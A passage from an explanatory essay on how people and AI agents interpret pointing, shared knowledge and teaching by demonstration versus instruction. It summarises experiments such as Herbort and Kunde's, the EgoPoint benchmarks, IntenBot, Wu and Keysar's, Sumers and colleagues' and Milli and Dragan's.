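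Another 12 observers received the correct rule in writing, with a diagram and a warning that the direction of the arm is often misleading. Their error was only about a quarter smaller. Seven of the 12 mentioned the rule when the researchers later asked how they had done the task, and their guesses were 11.6 cm too high. The other five were as far off as people who had never heard the rule. The groups are small and the researchers compared them only after the fact, but even the observers who seem to have followed the rule still guessed too high. Herbort and Kunde suspect this is because an outstretched arm is hard to ignore.

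Changing how people point also helped. In a third group, pointers rested their head on their shoulder, which brought the eye closer to the line of the arm and reduced the error at two and three metres. In a second experiment, pointers looked at the target, then closed their eyes before raising their arm, and the error fell by roughly half. Imagining a stick that extended the arm to the target made no reliable difference. None of these methods is practical for everyday use. The simpler advice in the 2015 paper is for pointers to aim a little lower than feels natural and for observers to guess a little lower than where the arm appears to point.

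Observers make similar guesses whether they stand beside the pointer or look over the pointer's shoulder. In the 2015 experiments, guesses from behind the shoulder were only about 3 cm lower than guesses from the side. Seeing the gesture through the pointer's eyes does help. In virtual reality, people with that view read the gesture along the line from the eye through the fingertip, as the pointer intends.

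Herbort and Kunde conclude that a machine should read a person's pointing gesture by following the line from the eye through the fingertip. They also conclude that a robot should point by aiming its arm straight at the target so that people understand the gesture, even if that looks less natural.

### How precise people are

Errors of 20 cm might suggest that pointing can only direct someone's attention to roughly the right area. Butterworth and Itakura (2000) had reached a similar view because their observers could not reliably distinguish targets less than 15 degrees apart, which is about 80 cm at a distance of three metres.

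Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, thought the earlier study's method was to blame. It used only six targets in a row, and a target at either end has one neighbour to confuse it with instead of two, so guessing alone produces better scores there. They instead printed a line of 70 small numbered boxes, never used the ten at either end, and seated the pointer and guesser side by side about 1.7 metres from the line.

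The average bias was 3.5 degrees when the line was horizontal and 2.5 degrees when it was vertical. It fell to 2.5 and 1.8 degrees when an experimenter did all the pointing in another experiment. That is about as accurate as people are at judging where someone is looking. Hiding the pointer's body and upper arm behind a board did not make guesses worse, so observers evidently needed to see only the forearm and hand.

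These figures are averages in which errors to the left and right partly cancel out, so a single guess can be further off than they suggest. The targets were also closer than most of those in Herbort and Kunde's experiments, and the guessers could take their time. Even so, the 15-degree limit was much too pessimistic. A bias of 3 degrees is about 16 cm at three metres, which is small enough for choosing between two paintings on a wall but too large for choosing between two jars on a shelf.

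In conversation, people rarely rely on pointing alone for such fine distinctions. Bangerter found in 2004 that people point less when pointing is likely to fail, and use more words to describe the object instead. The vertical error matters most when words don't help much, as when someone tries to show a friend one star among many.

### AI models looking at a pointing hand

Smart glasses film the wearer's hand from very near the wearer's eyes, the viewpoint from which people read pointing best. In early 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether multimodal AI models, which take images as well as text, can read pointing from this viewpoint.

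*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Bench, which has 10,567 questions about simulated scenes and 1,162 about real photographs. Eight volunteers wearing smart glasses supplied the photographs, naming each object as they pointed at it. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Ground, in which a model receives a picture, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy", and has to draw a box around the target. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPointVQA, a video benchmark in which models answer multiple-choice questions about clips of people pointing.

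The table gives percentage scores for models with no special training in pointing, on the real photographs and videos only. For EgoPoint-Ground, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover together. A dash means there is no score for that combination.

| | EgoPoint-Bench | EgoPoint-Ground | EgoPointVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0 | – | – |
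| GPT-5.2 Instant | 66.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3 | – | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1 | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.1 | 42.7 | – |
| People | 96.0 | 91.8 | – |
| Random choice | 28.9 | – | 26.2 |

All of these models had successors by the end of 2026, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current ones make them.

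Li, Gao and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In most cases, the model had chosen something right next to the finger, or had ignored the gesture and described something eye-catching elsewhere in the scene. Less often, it had found the correct object and then reasoned badly. In one photograph, a shopper points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one in the image, and both models answered about the brown jacket.

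Mentioning the gesture did not help. On simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro got 51% right when the question referred explicitly to the object the user was pointing at, and 60% when the question used only "this". On real photographs, accuracy was the same for both kinds of question. So if a model misunderstands "this", adding "the one I'm pointing at" may not help.

A model may sometimes answer correctly without following the finger, for example when the question is about writing and only one object in the picture has writing on it. EgoPoint-Ground gives some idea of how much models depend on such other clues. Qwen3-VL-8B put its box in the right place 56% of the time when it received neither the phrase nor the position of the hand. Adding the position raised this to 60%, and adding the phrase instead raised it to 65%.

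People could see the hand in the picture in all of these conditions, which presumably explains how they scored 93% with the phrase and no coordinates. The model benefited more from a vague phrase than from the exact position of the hand, which suggests that it identified many targets by what they were rather than by where the finger was pointing.

In video, a model may also have to keep track of the order of several gestures. GPT-5 was right on 76% of questions that asked only what the person was pointing at, but on 54% when the person pointed at several things in turn and the question depended on their order. An agent has to track order in the same way when a user points and says "swap this one with that one."

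### Teaching models to follow a finger

Training on pointing helps, though how much depends on the training and the test. Li, Gao and colleagues trained several open models further, using only simulated scenes, and the models' overall scores rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, went from 58% to 81% on new simulated scenes and from 58% to 72% on real photographs. Its score on the photographs matched that of Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't had this extra training.

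Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on photographs to the greater variety of real gestures and backgrounds. Their simulation of pointing may also have contributed. The software places a hand low in the picture and turns it until the index finger points at the object. People pointing at distant things tend to raise the fingertip onto their line of sight, so that it nearly covers the object. A model trained on the simulated hands learns to follow the direction of the finger, as observers did in Herbort and Kunde's experiments, while the people pointing lined up the fingertip with the object.

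Choi and colleagues found that training on examples alone helped a model much less than training combined with explicit information about the hand. InternVL3-8B identified 66% of pointed-at objects before further training, mostly on simulated videos, and 69% after it. To provide the hand information, separate software estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame, and a small added network condenses them into one token, a unit of input that the model reads alongside the frame. With these tokens, the model identified 75% of the objects.

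Simpler ways of giving the same information worked less well. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip onto the video brought the score to 70%, while drawing the hand points on the picture reduced it to 57%.

Choi and colleagues also gave the untrained model only the clearest frame of each gesture instead of 32 frames spread over the clip. Its score on identifying the object fell from 66% to 61%. The movement before and after the clearest moment evidently carries some information, which an agent misses if it receives a single snapshot of a pointing user.

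Li, Liu and colleagues improved Qwen3-VL's results without training it, by having it work in steps. The model first estimates which way the hand is pointing and extends a line in that direction. It then lists the objects along the line and picks the one that best fits the user's words, or rejects them all if none fits. On real photographs, this raised the score from 70% to 82%. People scored 92%, so the method closed about half the gap.

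### Letting the user choose the reading

Software that sometimes misidentifies what a user is pointing at can show the user its interpretation before it acts. IntenBot, a system for giving instructions to a household robot, does this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*IntenBot*, 2026) designed it for casual gestures, reasoning that people who ask a friend for something often wave a hand vaguely while looking elsewhere.

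The user wears a headset that tracks the eyes and fingers, and a ring with a button. The user speaks while touching the button, and presses it to record where the eyes and any extended thumbs or index fingers are aimed at that moment. The software collects the objects near those directions and passes them to GPT-4o with a transcript of the speech and a description of the home. The model's instructions are to give speech the most weight and to treat gaze and pointing equally.

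In the first version that Liu and colleagues tested, the system considered everything within 14 degrees of the user's gaze and 11 degrees of the finger. At three metres, 11 degrees is nearly 60 cm in every direction, which will often include several objects. GPT-4o therefore writes nine possible instructions, ordered from most to least likely. The headset shows three at a time, and the user picks one by looking at it and pressing the ring.

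The list lets the user point imprecisely, because the right object only has to be among the candidates. Each candidate is a complete instruction, so the list can also offer different interpretations of what the robot should do with the object. The list appears every time, so IntenBot does not rely on the model to detect when clarification is needed, which the models in the puzzle experiments seldom did.

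Liu and colleagues first had 12 people give commands in a virtual home with seven rooms and 95 objects. The participants used three methods:

- a complete spoken command, such as "Please bring me the wine in the living room"
- a complete spoken command with gaze or pointing added
- a shortened command that left out at least one necessary detail, such as "Bring me that", with gaze or pointing to supply it

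In the examples, the gesture reduces nine words to three. The shortened commands also had significantly fewer words than either kind of complete command across the experiment. But they did not take less time, and half the participants explained that they had spoken first and then pointed or looked.

Across the three methods, the right instruction was among the nine candidates in 95.4% of trials. The figure was 73.6% before the researchers corrected the speech recogniser's mistakes with non-native English speakers and discounted cases in which GPT-4o had split a request about several objects into separate instructions. The 95.4% is also generous because they chose the 14 and 11 degrees to give the best results on the same trials. It counts a trial as a success if any of the nine candidates was right, so it does not show how often the robot would have been right without asking.

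Complete spoken commands with no gesture were significantly more accurate than shortened ones. The difference was clearest when people wanted several objects or wanted the robot to move something from one place to another. For single objects, both methods that used gestures were over 95% accurate.

In a second experiment, 12 other people used the finished system in their native language. This time they tried complete spoken commands, a free mixture of speech, gaze and pointing, and a very terse style, such as saying just "Bring" while pointing. They received brief training in the terse style. It again needed significantly fewer words, but it was less accurate than the free mixture at the first attempt and took longer overall, because people had to repeat themselves. When they could try a second time, every method was over 90% accurate.

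The free mixture was about as fast and accurate as complete speech, and people found it less mentally demanding. They could point to an object in front of them and name one in another room. Saving a few words made little difference to the total time because GPT-4o took about 15 seconds to write its list. The experiment supports letting people choose how much to say more than it supports replacing words with gestures.

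### Gaze, cursors and drawings

IntenBot gives gaze as much weight as pointing, although people more often look at something because it has their attention than to point it out. People also need their eyes for other tasks. For some of the commands in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, participants also had to watch a stream of colour words, and the effort interfered with both looking and pointing at the object they wanted.

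Research on remote collaboration shows how much this difference matters. In *Gaze Transfer in Remote Cooperation* (Müller and colleagues, 2013), pairs solved a puzzle in which one partner knew the solution and the other moved the pieces. The partner who knew the solution gave instructions by speech alone, gaze alone, speech with a cursor showing where they were looking, or speech with a mouse cursor. Pairs did better with either cursor than with speech alone.

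But the partner moving the pieces responded more slowly to the gaze cursor than to the mouse, apparently unsure whether a given look was an instruction. The pairs made up for this by talking more. They described pieces more explicitly and used fewer words like "this" and "that", so they did some of the describing that a pointer is supposed to make unnecessary. Unlike a mouse cursor, which mostly goes where its user sends it, a gaze cursor also follows the eyes as they search and check, so the partner has to guess which looks are instructions. An agent that receives gaze data has the same problem, so it has good reason to wait for a word or a click before treating a glance as a request.

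In *Gestures Over Video Streams to Support Remote Collaboration on Physical Tasks*, Fussell, Setlock and colleagues (2004) studied helpers who guide a distant worker while watching the work on video. One study gave helpers a cursor for pointing at objects in the video, and another gave them a pen for drawing on it. They concluded that pointing alone is not enough and that a useful tool must also convey representational gestures, which show the shape of an object or the action to perform on it. Because the cursor and the pen were tested in separate studies, the comparison between them is indirect.

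A cursor can show a worker which part to pick up. A drawing, such as a curved arrow, can also show which way to turn it. Drawings that vanished after a few seconds worked better than drawings the helper had to erase. An old arrow left on the video can mislead a worker, just as an old selection can mislead an agent.

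## Partners who share more knowledge and explain less

Instead of describing something, a speaker can point at it or use a name that both people know. But the name doesn't help a listener who never learned it. In *The Effect of Information Overlap on Communication Effectiveness* (2007), the psychologists Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar investigated whether people forget this when they share a lot of knowledge.

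Forty pairs of Chicago students played a game with 24 odd shapes. One student in each pair, the director, memorised a made-up name for every shape. In half of the pairs the partner learned 18 of the names, and in the other half the partner learned 6. Directors knew how much their partner had learned. The director then had to name or describe a shape so that the partner could pick it out of three on a screen.

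Directors used more names with partners who knew 18 of them, including more of the names those partners had never learned. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, pairs who shared more knowledge were almost twice as likely to need further questions before the partner chose.

Wu and Keysar's explanation is that directors use a rule of thumb, estimating how much they have in common with their partner instead of remembering which names the partner has learned. If they have a lot in common, directors treat what they know themselves as shared.

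The rule can be reasonable. Suppose a director cannot remember whether the partner learned a particular name. Adding a description takes *c* seconds, and sorting out a confusion takes *k* seconds. Leaving out the description saves time on average if the chance that the partner doesn't know the name, multiplied by *k*, is less than *c*. With a partner who knows 18 of the 24 names, that chance is 1/4, so the bare name saves time if *k* is less than four times *c*. With a partner who knows 6, the chance is 3/4, so *k* has to be less than one and a third times *c*. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) makes a similar point in Bayesian terms. People mostly talk to others who resemble them, so their own knowledge is a reasonable first guess at what the other person knows.

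### A name alone, or a name with a description

Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus repeated the experiment in *To Name or to Describe* (2012) and got the same basic results. They also found that directors mostly gave only the name when both partners had learned it. When directors used a name that only they knew, they nearly always went on to describe the shape, with phrases such as "Inta, the yellow thing that looks like a worm". Further evidence indicated that directors had planned the description from the start rather than adding it because the partner looked lost.

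This is a serious problem for the rule of thumb, because a director who assumed that the partner knew the names would have no reason to add descriptions to exactly the ones the partner had not learned. Counting every use of a name as a lapse overlooks that most of these directors were explaining what they meant.

It is less clear why directors used the name at all. Heller and colleagues suggested that the directors were teaching it for later use. But in a 2013 study, Gorman and colleagues told directors that each item would come up only once, so teaching was pointless. Those directors combined unshared names with descriptions even more often.

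The same researchers also studied how directors keep track of which names their partners know. In Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues (2011), *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*, directors learned names for 24 cartoon monsters and robots, and their partners learned half of them. Some directors learned the shared names sitting next to their partner. Others learned them next to a third person, or alone, while the partner learned the same names separately. All the directors knew which names their partner had learned, so the groups differed only in how they came to know this.

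Afterwards, directors who had learned with their partner were 98% accurate at saying which names were shared, compared with 96% for those who had learned with a third person and 91% for those who had learned alone. During the game, the less experience directors had shared with their partner, the more often they used an unshared name with no description. They also began to ask questions such as "Do you know Inta?", which suggests they knew they were unsure.

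These groups are small, with ten pairs learning separately and ten learning with a third person. The advantage of learning together also has more than one possible explanation. A director who learned the shared names in company and the others alone has two different occasions to remember, which would help even if the partner's presence had no effect of its own. The 2013 results suggest that this explains a good part of the advantage. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus report that directors who had learned with a third person avoided bare unshared names nearly as well as those who had learned with their partner, though they hedged more, adding descriptions even to names the partner knew.

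As Wu and Keysar observed, people use more names, including unshared ones, with a partner who knows more of what they know. But the idea that they do so because they stop distinguishing shared names from unshared ones is not correct in its simple form. People distinguish them well after learning together, and less well when they have only been told what the other person knows.

### Speakers who think they got through

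A speaker who has explained too little can still correct this if they notice that the listener is lost. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) tested how well speakers notice. Schonwlad describes the set-up in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, written for the university's news office. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey one meaning of each. Twelve had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four contained an ambiguous word. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

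Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, but the true figure was 61%. Listeners were as confident when they got the meaning wrong as when they got it right.

Schonwlad also writes that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong in 46% of cases, while the opposite mistake occurred in only 12%. Those percentages do not fit the totals. They do fit if 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers took for successes, and 12% is the share of understood sentences that they took for failures:

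0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% ≈ 72%.

On that reading, speakers who believed they had been understood were wrong about a quarter of the time. They also missed nearly half of the misunderstandings, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on the speaker to catch them.

Knowing the intended meaning does not seem to be enough to produce the illusion. Another 37 people who knew what the speaker meant listened to recordings and estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it hard for people to recognise how unclear their own words are.

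The 39% figure is weak evidence of how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary life, because Keysar and Henly chose sentences that intonation can barely disambiguate and presented them without context. But a later experiment with ambiguous Chinese phrases, quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, also found overconfidence. Speakers overestimated their listeners' success by 26 percentage points, and listeners overestimated their own by 41.

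In *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers*, by Carter, Epley and colleagues, people trying to convey the meaning of ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers argue that people keep track of what a stranger may not know but do so less with a friend. This supports Wu and Keysar only indirectly, because friends differ from strangers in more than how much knowledge they share.

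### Does the same thing happen with AI agents?

Carried over to AI agents, these results suggest the following argument:

1. The more of a workspace the user and the agent share, the less the user says.
2. Some of what the user leaves out is something the agent doesn't have.
3. Therefore, sharing a workspace causes some misunderstandings that would not otherwise have happened.

There is good evidence that a shared view shortens instructions between people, as it did in the Lego experiment. But access to the same information may not be enough. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), directors described unusual figures to one partner and then to another. By the end of the first conversation, they had cut their long descriptions to short phrases. They kept using these phrases with a second partner who had silently taken part in that conversation. They communicated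 less efficiently with one who had not taken part, even if that person had overheard everything and seen the figures. Users may likewise keep explaining things to an agent that reads their open files if they think of it as more like an eavesdropper than a participant.

The evidence on AI partners is mixed. When people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, a shared view did not significantly change how much the pairs wrote. But people do adjust how much they say to what they think their partner knows. In *The role of prior knowledge and expertise on choice of referring expression*, speakers were more likely to use a bare name or other name form with a partner they considered more knowledgeable, and users now have reason to think of language models as very knowledgeable.

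In *HOW TO DO THINGS WITH PROMPTS*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) found that people have become less explicit with ChatGPT. They compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users chose to make public. For the prompts that asked for a task (661 from 2023 and 675 from 2025), they recorded whether the user named the action, as in "Translate the text below," or left the model to work it out, as in "here is the song." The share that named the action fell by 14.9 percentage points.

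| Task prompts that name the action | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt in a conversation | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Later prompts | 59.2% | 43.6% |
| All | 62.9% | 48.0% |

The 2025 sample had a larger share of later prompts, which can depend on what came before (as "do the same for the rest" does), but this explains very little of the change. With the 2023 mix of first and later prompts, the 2025 figure would still have been about 49%.

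Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to trust the model to infer what they want. Their data show that users as a group now leave more unsaid, but not whether individual users changed, because far more people were using ChatGPT by 2025 and the newcomers may write differently. In a preliminary sample from a forum about prompting techniques, prompts instead became more explicit. The main limitation is that the data come from chat rather than shared workspaces, so they don't show whether a shared screen or an open file causes users to leave more unsaid. The nearest thing to a workspace in the data is a prompt consisting only of pasted material, such as code with no instruction. Such prompts rose from 38 to 75.

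It is plausible that a shared workspace makes users say less. This is well supported for human pairs, but these data don't establish it for AI agents.

### When the missing part is not shared

The claim that users sometimes leave out things the agent lacks is easier to defend. A user who types "implement this plan" with a file open is relying on the agent to have that file and to take it as the plan. The user has usually learned from a settings page or an icon what the agent can see. This resembles the position of the directors in Gorman and colleagues' study who knew what their partner had been taught but had learned alone. Those directors made the most mistakes.

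An agent may also have lost information it once had. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus trained two people as experts on a role-playing game full of invented names. The experts guided new players through the game, and the next day they judged which names a player knew. When an expert expected a player from their own group to know a name, the player didn't know it 27.6% of the time. For players the other expert had guided, the figure was 42.7%. Measured against what the players had learned the day before, the error rates were only 2% and 11.7%. The experts were mostly right about what the players had learned but had not allowed for forgetting. A user can make the same mistake by assuming an agent still knows a naming scheme they explained yesterday, when the agent has started a new session without that conversation.

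After one task in which the experts heard the players talk about the creatures, their unfounded expectations about unfamiliar players fell from 42.7% to 9.4%. They could tell a good deal about what a player knew from whether the player used a name or resorted to a description. The study had only two experts, who repeatedly filled in questionnaires about their partners' knowledge, so it shows what people can do more than what they usually do. The improvement also depends on a partner whose wording reveals what they know. In the puzzle experiments, the AI models tended to repeat the director's own descriptions, which gives a user much less evidence of what the model knows.

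### New misunderstandings, and how many

Users might leave out information the agent lacks even without a shared workspace, so such omissions alone would not show that the workspace caused them. Wu and Keysar's experiment includes the comparison needed to separate the two. Directors were more likely to use a name their partner didn't know when the partner knew most of the other names, so at least some of the resulting confusion came from having more knowledge in common.

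Sharing more knowledge can still reduce misunderstandings overall. Suppose each of the 24 shapes comes up once, and one partner knows 6 of the names while another knows 18. If directors use a bare name for 5% of the 18 shapes whose names the first partner doesn't know, they cause 0.9 confusions on average. If they double that rate to 10% for the 6 names the second partner doesn't know, they cause 0.6. The rate would have to more than triple before sharing more knowledge led to more confusion overall. Wu and Keysar concluded that sharing more can help communication overall while making it less effective in places.

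The harm a confusion does depends on whether anyone clears it up. Partners in Gorman and colleagues' experiments chose the right picture 99% of the time, even when directors had learned alone and more often used unshared names on their own. They could talk freely, so an unfamiliar name might lead to a question but seldom to a wrong answer. GPT-4.1, which seldom asked for clarification in the puzzle experiments, would be more likely to guess, and the user, like Keysar and Henly's speakers, may well not notice.

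The argument also leaves out misunderstandings that arise when the agent has something the user doesn't know about. *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication* (Keysar, 2008) describes a game in which a director asks someone to "move the small truck". The director can see two trucks, a large one and a smaller one. The person following the instruction can also see a third, smaller still, which is hidden from the director. Although the experimenters made it very clear that the director could not see this truck and would not ask for it, adults often looked at it first, and reached for it in 21% of those cases. In games of this type, around 80% of adults made such an error at least once. Carter and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when the director was a friend.

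The director's instruction was adequate for the trucks the director could see. Similarly, a user with two drafts on the screen may ask an agent to delete "the short one", and the agent may find an even shorter draft in a tab the user has forgotten.

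## Teaching by showing compared with teaching by telling

A user who wants one box enlarged only has to identify the box and the change, but a user who wants an agent to deal with a hundred boxes, or with next month's invoices, has to teach it a rule that covers cases neither has looked at yet. The user can state the rule, or handle a few cases and let the agent infer the rule from them.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in an online game for pairs of people. The screen held 20 objects, five in each corner. Each was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Collecting some kinds earned a point, and collecting the others lost a point. The learner steered a character around the screen to collect objects. Both players could see what the objects looked like, but only the teacher could see what they were worth.

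In each of ten rounds, the learner had 30 seconds to plan and eight seconds to collect objects. Some teachers then taught by typing messages, which the learner could not answer, and others by replaying the round themselves while the learner watched. At the end, learners said what they thought each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

The researchers varied the complexity of the rule, measured by the number of feature terms in its shortest statement. Both methods worked less well as the rules became more complex, but the drop was larger for demonstration. The last column of the table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, compares the odds that a learner classified an object correctly.

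| Rule | Feature terms | Odds of a correct answer with messages, relative to demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, such as "blue is good" | 1 | 1.2 times |
| Two features combined, such as "solid pink and hollow blue are good" | 4 | 2.3 times |
| Three features combined | 6 | 3.6 times |

For example, if learners got 60% of answers right after demonstrations, odds 2.3 times as high would mean 78% after messages. The regression assumes that the advantage of messages grows steadily with complexity, so the three figures are smoother than the raw scores would be. The analysis includes all 208 pairs who finished. Learners started at roughly zero points a round and averaged 3.3 by the tenth round, so most teachers conveyed something useful.

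Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. If the teacher collects mostly triangles, a learner may decide that triangles are good and everything else is bad. An agent could make the same mistake, and the user might not notice until the rule fails on a later case, because it fits most of what the user did.

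### When teachers cannot see the features

Sumers and colleagues' explanation is that words can refer directly to features such as "pink" and "hollow", while a demonstration uses particular objects, so the learner has to work out which features matter. They tested this with another 284 pairs by hiding the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers could see where the good objects were, but not the features the learner would recognise them by.

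Teaching by message worked much worse when teachers could not see the features. These teachers wrote messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which does not help in the next round, when the objects have moved. They wrote more than teachers who could see the features, but their learners learned less. Even with the simplest rule, these learners scored fewer points over the whole game than learners who watched demonstrations.

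Demonstration hardly changed. In three quarters of demonstrations, the teacher earned the highest possible score, which doesn't require knowing what the learner sees. A user and an agent can be in a similar position when the user sees a rendered page and the agent sees its code. The user's word for a feature may match nothing in the code, but the agent can still record which elements the user changed.

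Demonstration puts more of the work on the learner. With the two-feature rule, teachers who demonstrated it found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. Teachers and learners who used messages agreed about the difficulty. A user who finds a task easy to demonstrate therefore has little reason to think that the agent learned it easily.

Even when teacher and learner can both see the features, a teacher using words can leave some out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who typed named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Learners got precise information, but only about what the teacher thought to mention.

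*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in neural networks trained to teach each other. Demonstration worked better for easy tasks and language for hard ones. In Sumers and colleagues' study of people, however, demonstration never clearly outperformed language as long as teachers could see the features.

That game favours words because every feature in the rules has a short, familiar name. People still teach music, dance, cooking and surgery by demonstrating, although these fields have large specialised vocabularies. The game also tested showing and telling separately, while a cooking teacher can explain how to chop while chopping.

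### Doing a task and showing how to do it

Most of the demonstrating teachers just played as well as they could, but people can also change what they do to make it more informative. A parent teaching a child to tie shoelaces, for example, goes slowly, exaggerates some movements and repeats others. Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied this in *Communication in Action* (2020) with a player who moves around a grid of coloured tiles.

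Reaching the yellow goal tile earns ten points and ends the round. White tiles are always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles may each be safe, which costs nothing, or dangerous, which costs two points. The player knows which colours are safe, but an observer does not. Suppose that orange and blue are safe and purple is dangerous:

1. A player who only wants the points takes an efficient route, which might cross an orange tile and no other colour.
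2. The observer can infer that orange is probably safe. But the player may have avoided blue and purple because they were dangerous, or had no reason to go there.
3. A player who wants to show which colours are safe takes a detour through orange and blue. The player may stay on coloured tiles when white ones are available, or go back and forth between the two colours.
4. The detour makes little sense as a way of reaching the goal, so the observer looks for another explanation. The obvious one is that orange and blue are safe and that the player is avoiding purple.

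Ho and colleagues asked 29 people just to play and another 29 to play in a way that would teach a partner. The teaching group crossed more coloured tiles and a wider variety of colours. This detour does not lower a player's score, because steps on safe tiles lose no points.

People who are showing someone a goal make it clearer even when this hardly seems necessary. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first presented at a conference in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues put three possible goals on a grid. A player could reach one of them by going up and then right, or right and then up, but a player heading for another goal might also go right first. Either route would reveal the goal once the player arrived. Even so, people who were showing the goal chose the less ambiguous kind of route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only playing.

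Ho and colleagues tested what observers learn by showing new participants the 464 recordings from the coloured-tile game. They told some of these observers that the player was trying to teach them, whether or not this was true. The odds of judging a colour correctly were about 50% higher when the player really was teaching, and about 14% higher when observers were told that the player was teaching.

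Observers' confidence rose by 3.3 points out of 100 when the person in the recording was teaching, and by 3.6 when observers believed they were watching a lesson. This belief added about as much confidence as a real lesson did, but much less accuracy.

In a second game, players risked losing points by showing. Some tiles could launch the player over a dangerous tile, and the player knew whether they usually worked or usually failed. Landing on the dangerous tile lost the player ten points, yet people who were teaching took more of these risky jumps than people who were only playing. Even a failed jump is informative, because it suggests that the player expected it to work. Observers again learned more from people who were teaching, but telling observers that the player was teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that it had little room to help because there were only two possible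 answers.

### When a robot mistakes doing for showing

An agent watching a user may not know whether the user is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they just pursue a goal, and pedagogic if they act to teach the robot what the goal is. They asked whether it does more harm to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

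In one example, a robot has learned that walking on pavement is allowed but not whether walking on grass is. A person can reach the same place by either surface. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to

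0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

If this second robot watches a literal person, it can become certain of something false. The person may have taken the pavement for no particular reason, but the robot will avoid the grass from then on, even though grass is allowed. In the reverse case, a pedagogic person keeps off forbidden grass to teach a robot that assumes the person is literal. That robot still assigns a one-in-three chance to grass being allowed, so it has learned less than it could have, but its best guess is right.

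The table shows each combination's score, which is the average squared difference between the robot's belief and the truth, with 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "forbidden". Lower scores are better.

| | Person is literal | Person is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes a literal person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Robot assumes a pedagogic person | 0.25 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, with ties possible, in any task where the person and the robot want the same outcome. The proof has three steps:

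1. With a pedagogic person, the robot does at least as well by assuming that the person is pedagogic as by assuming anything else.
2. With a robot that assumes the person is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because the teaching is designed for exactly such a robot.
3. With a literal person, the robot does at least as well by assuming that the person is literal.

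Taking a literal person for a teacher therefore comes last, and failing to notice that someone is teaching can never be worse.

The proof ranks the two mistakes without accounting for how often each would happen. If a fraction *q* of people are pedagogic, the average error in the grass example is *q*/18 + (1 − *q*)/6 for the robot that assumes people are literal, and (1 − *q*)/4 for the robot that assumes they are pedagogic. The second robot does better when *q* is above 60%. An agent should therefore take into account any good reason to think it is getting a lesson, such as the user saying "watch how I do this".

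The case for the literal assumption was stronger with real people than the theory predicts. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile game. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were only playing, as predicted. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance.

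This may be partly because people differ. Of those asked to teach, 30% behaved more like the model of a literal person. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways. Assuming a blend of the two behaviours made predictions of people's moves more accurate but did not improve the robot's guesses about which colours were safe.

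Ho and colleagues' human observers did not have this problem. They did no worse when the researchers wrongly told them that an ordinary player was teaching. The observers may have drawn weaker conclusions than the robot, which applies its assumption rigidly.

Suppose a designer changes three headings as examples for an agent to follow and leaves the fourth alone. If the agent assumes that everything the designer does is part of the demonstration, it may conclude that the fourth heading is a deliberate exception, when the designer just hadn't reached it yet.

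### What words and demonstrations can each express

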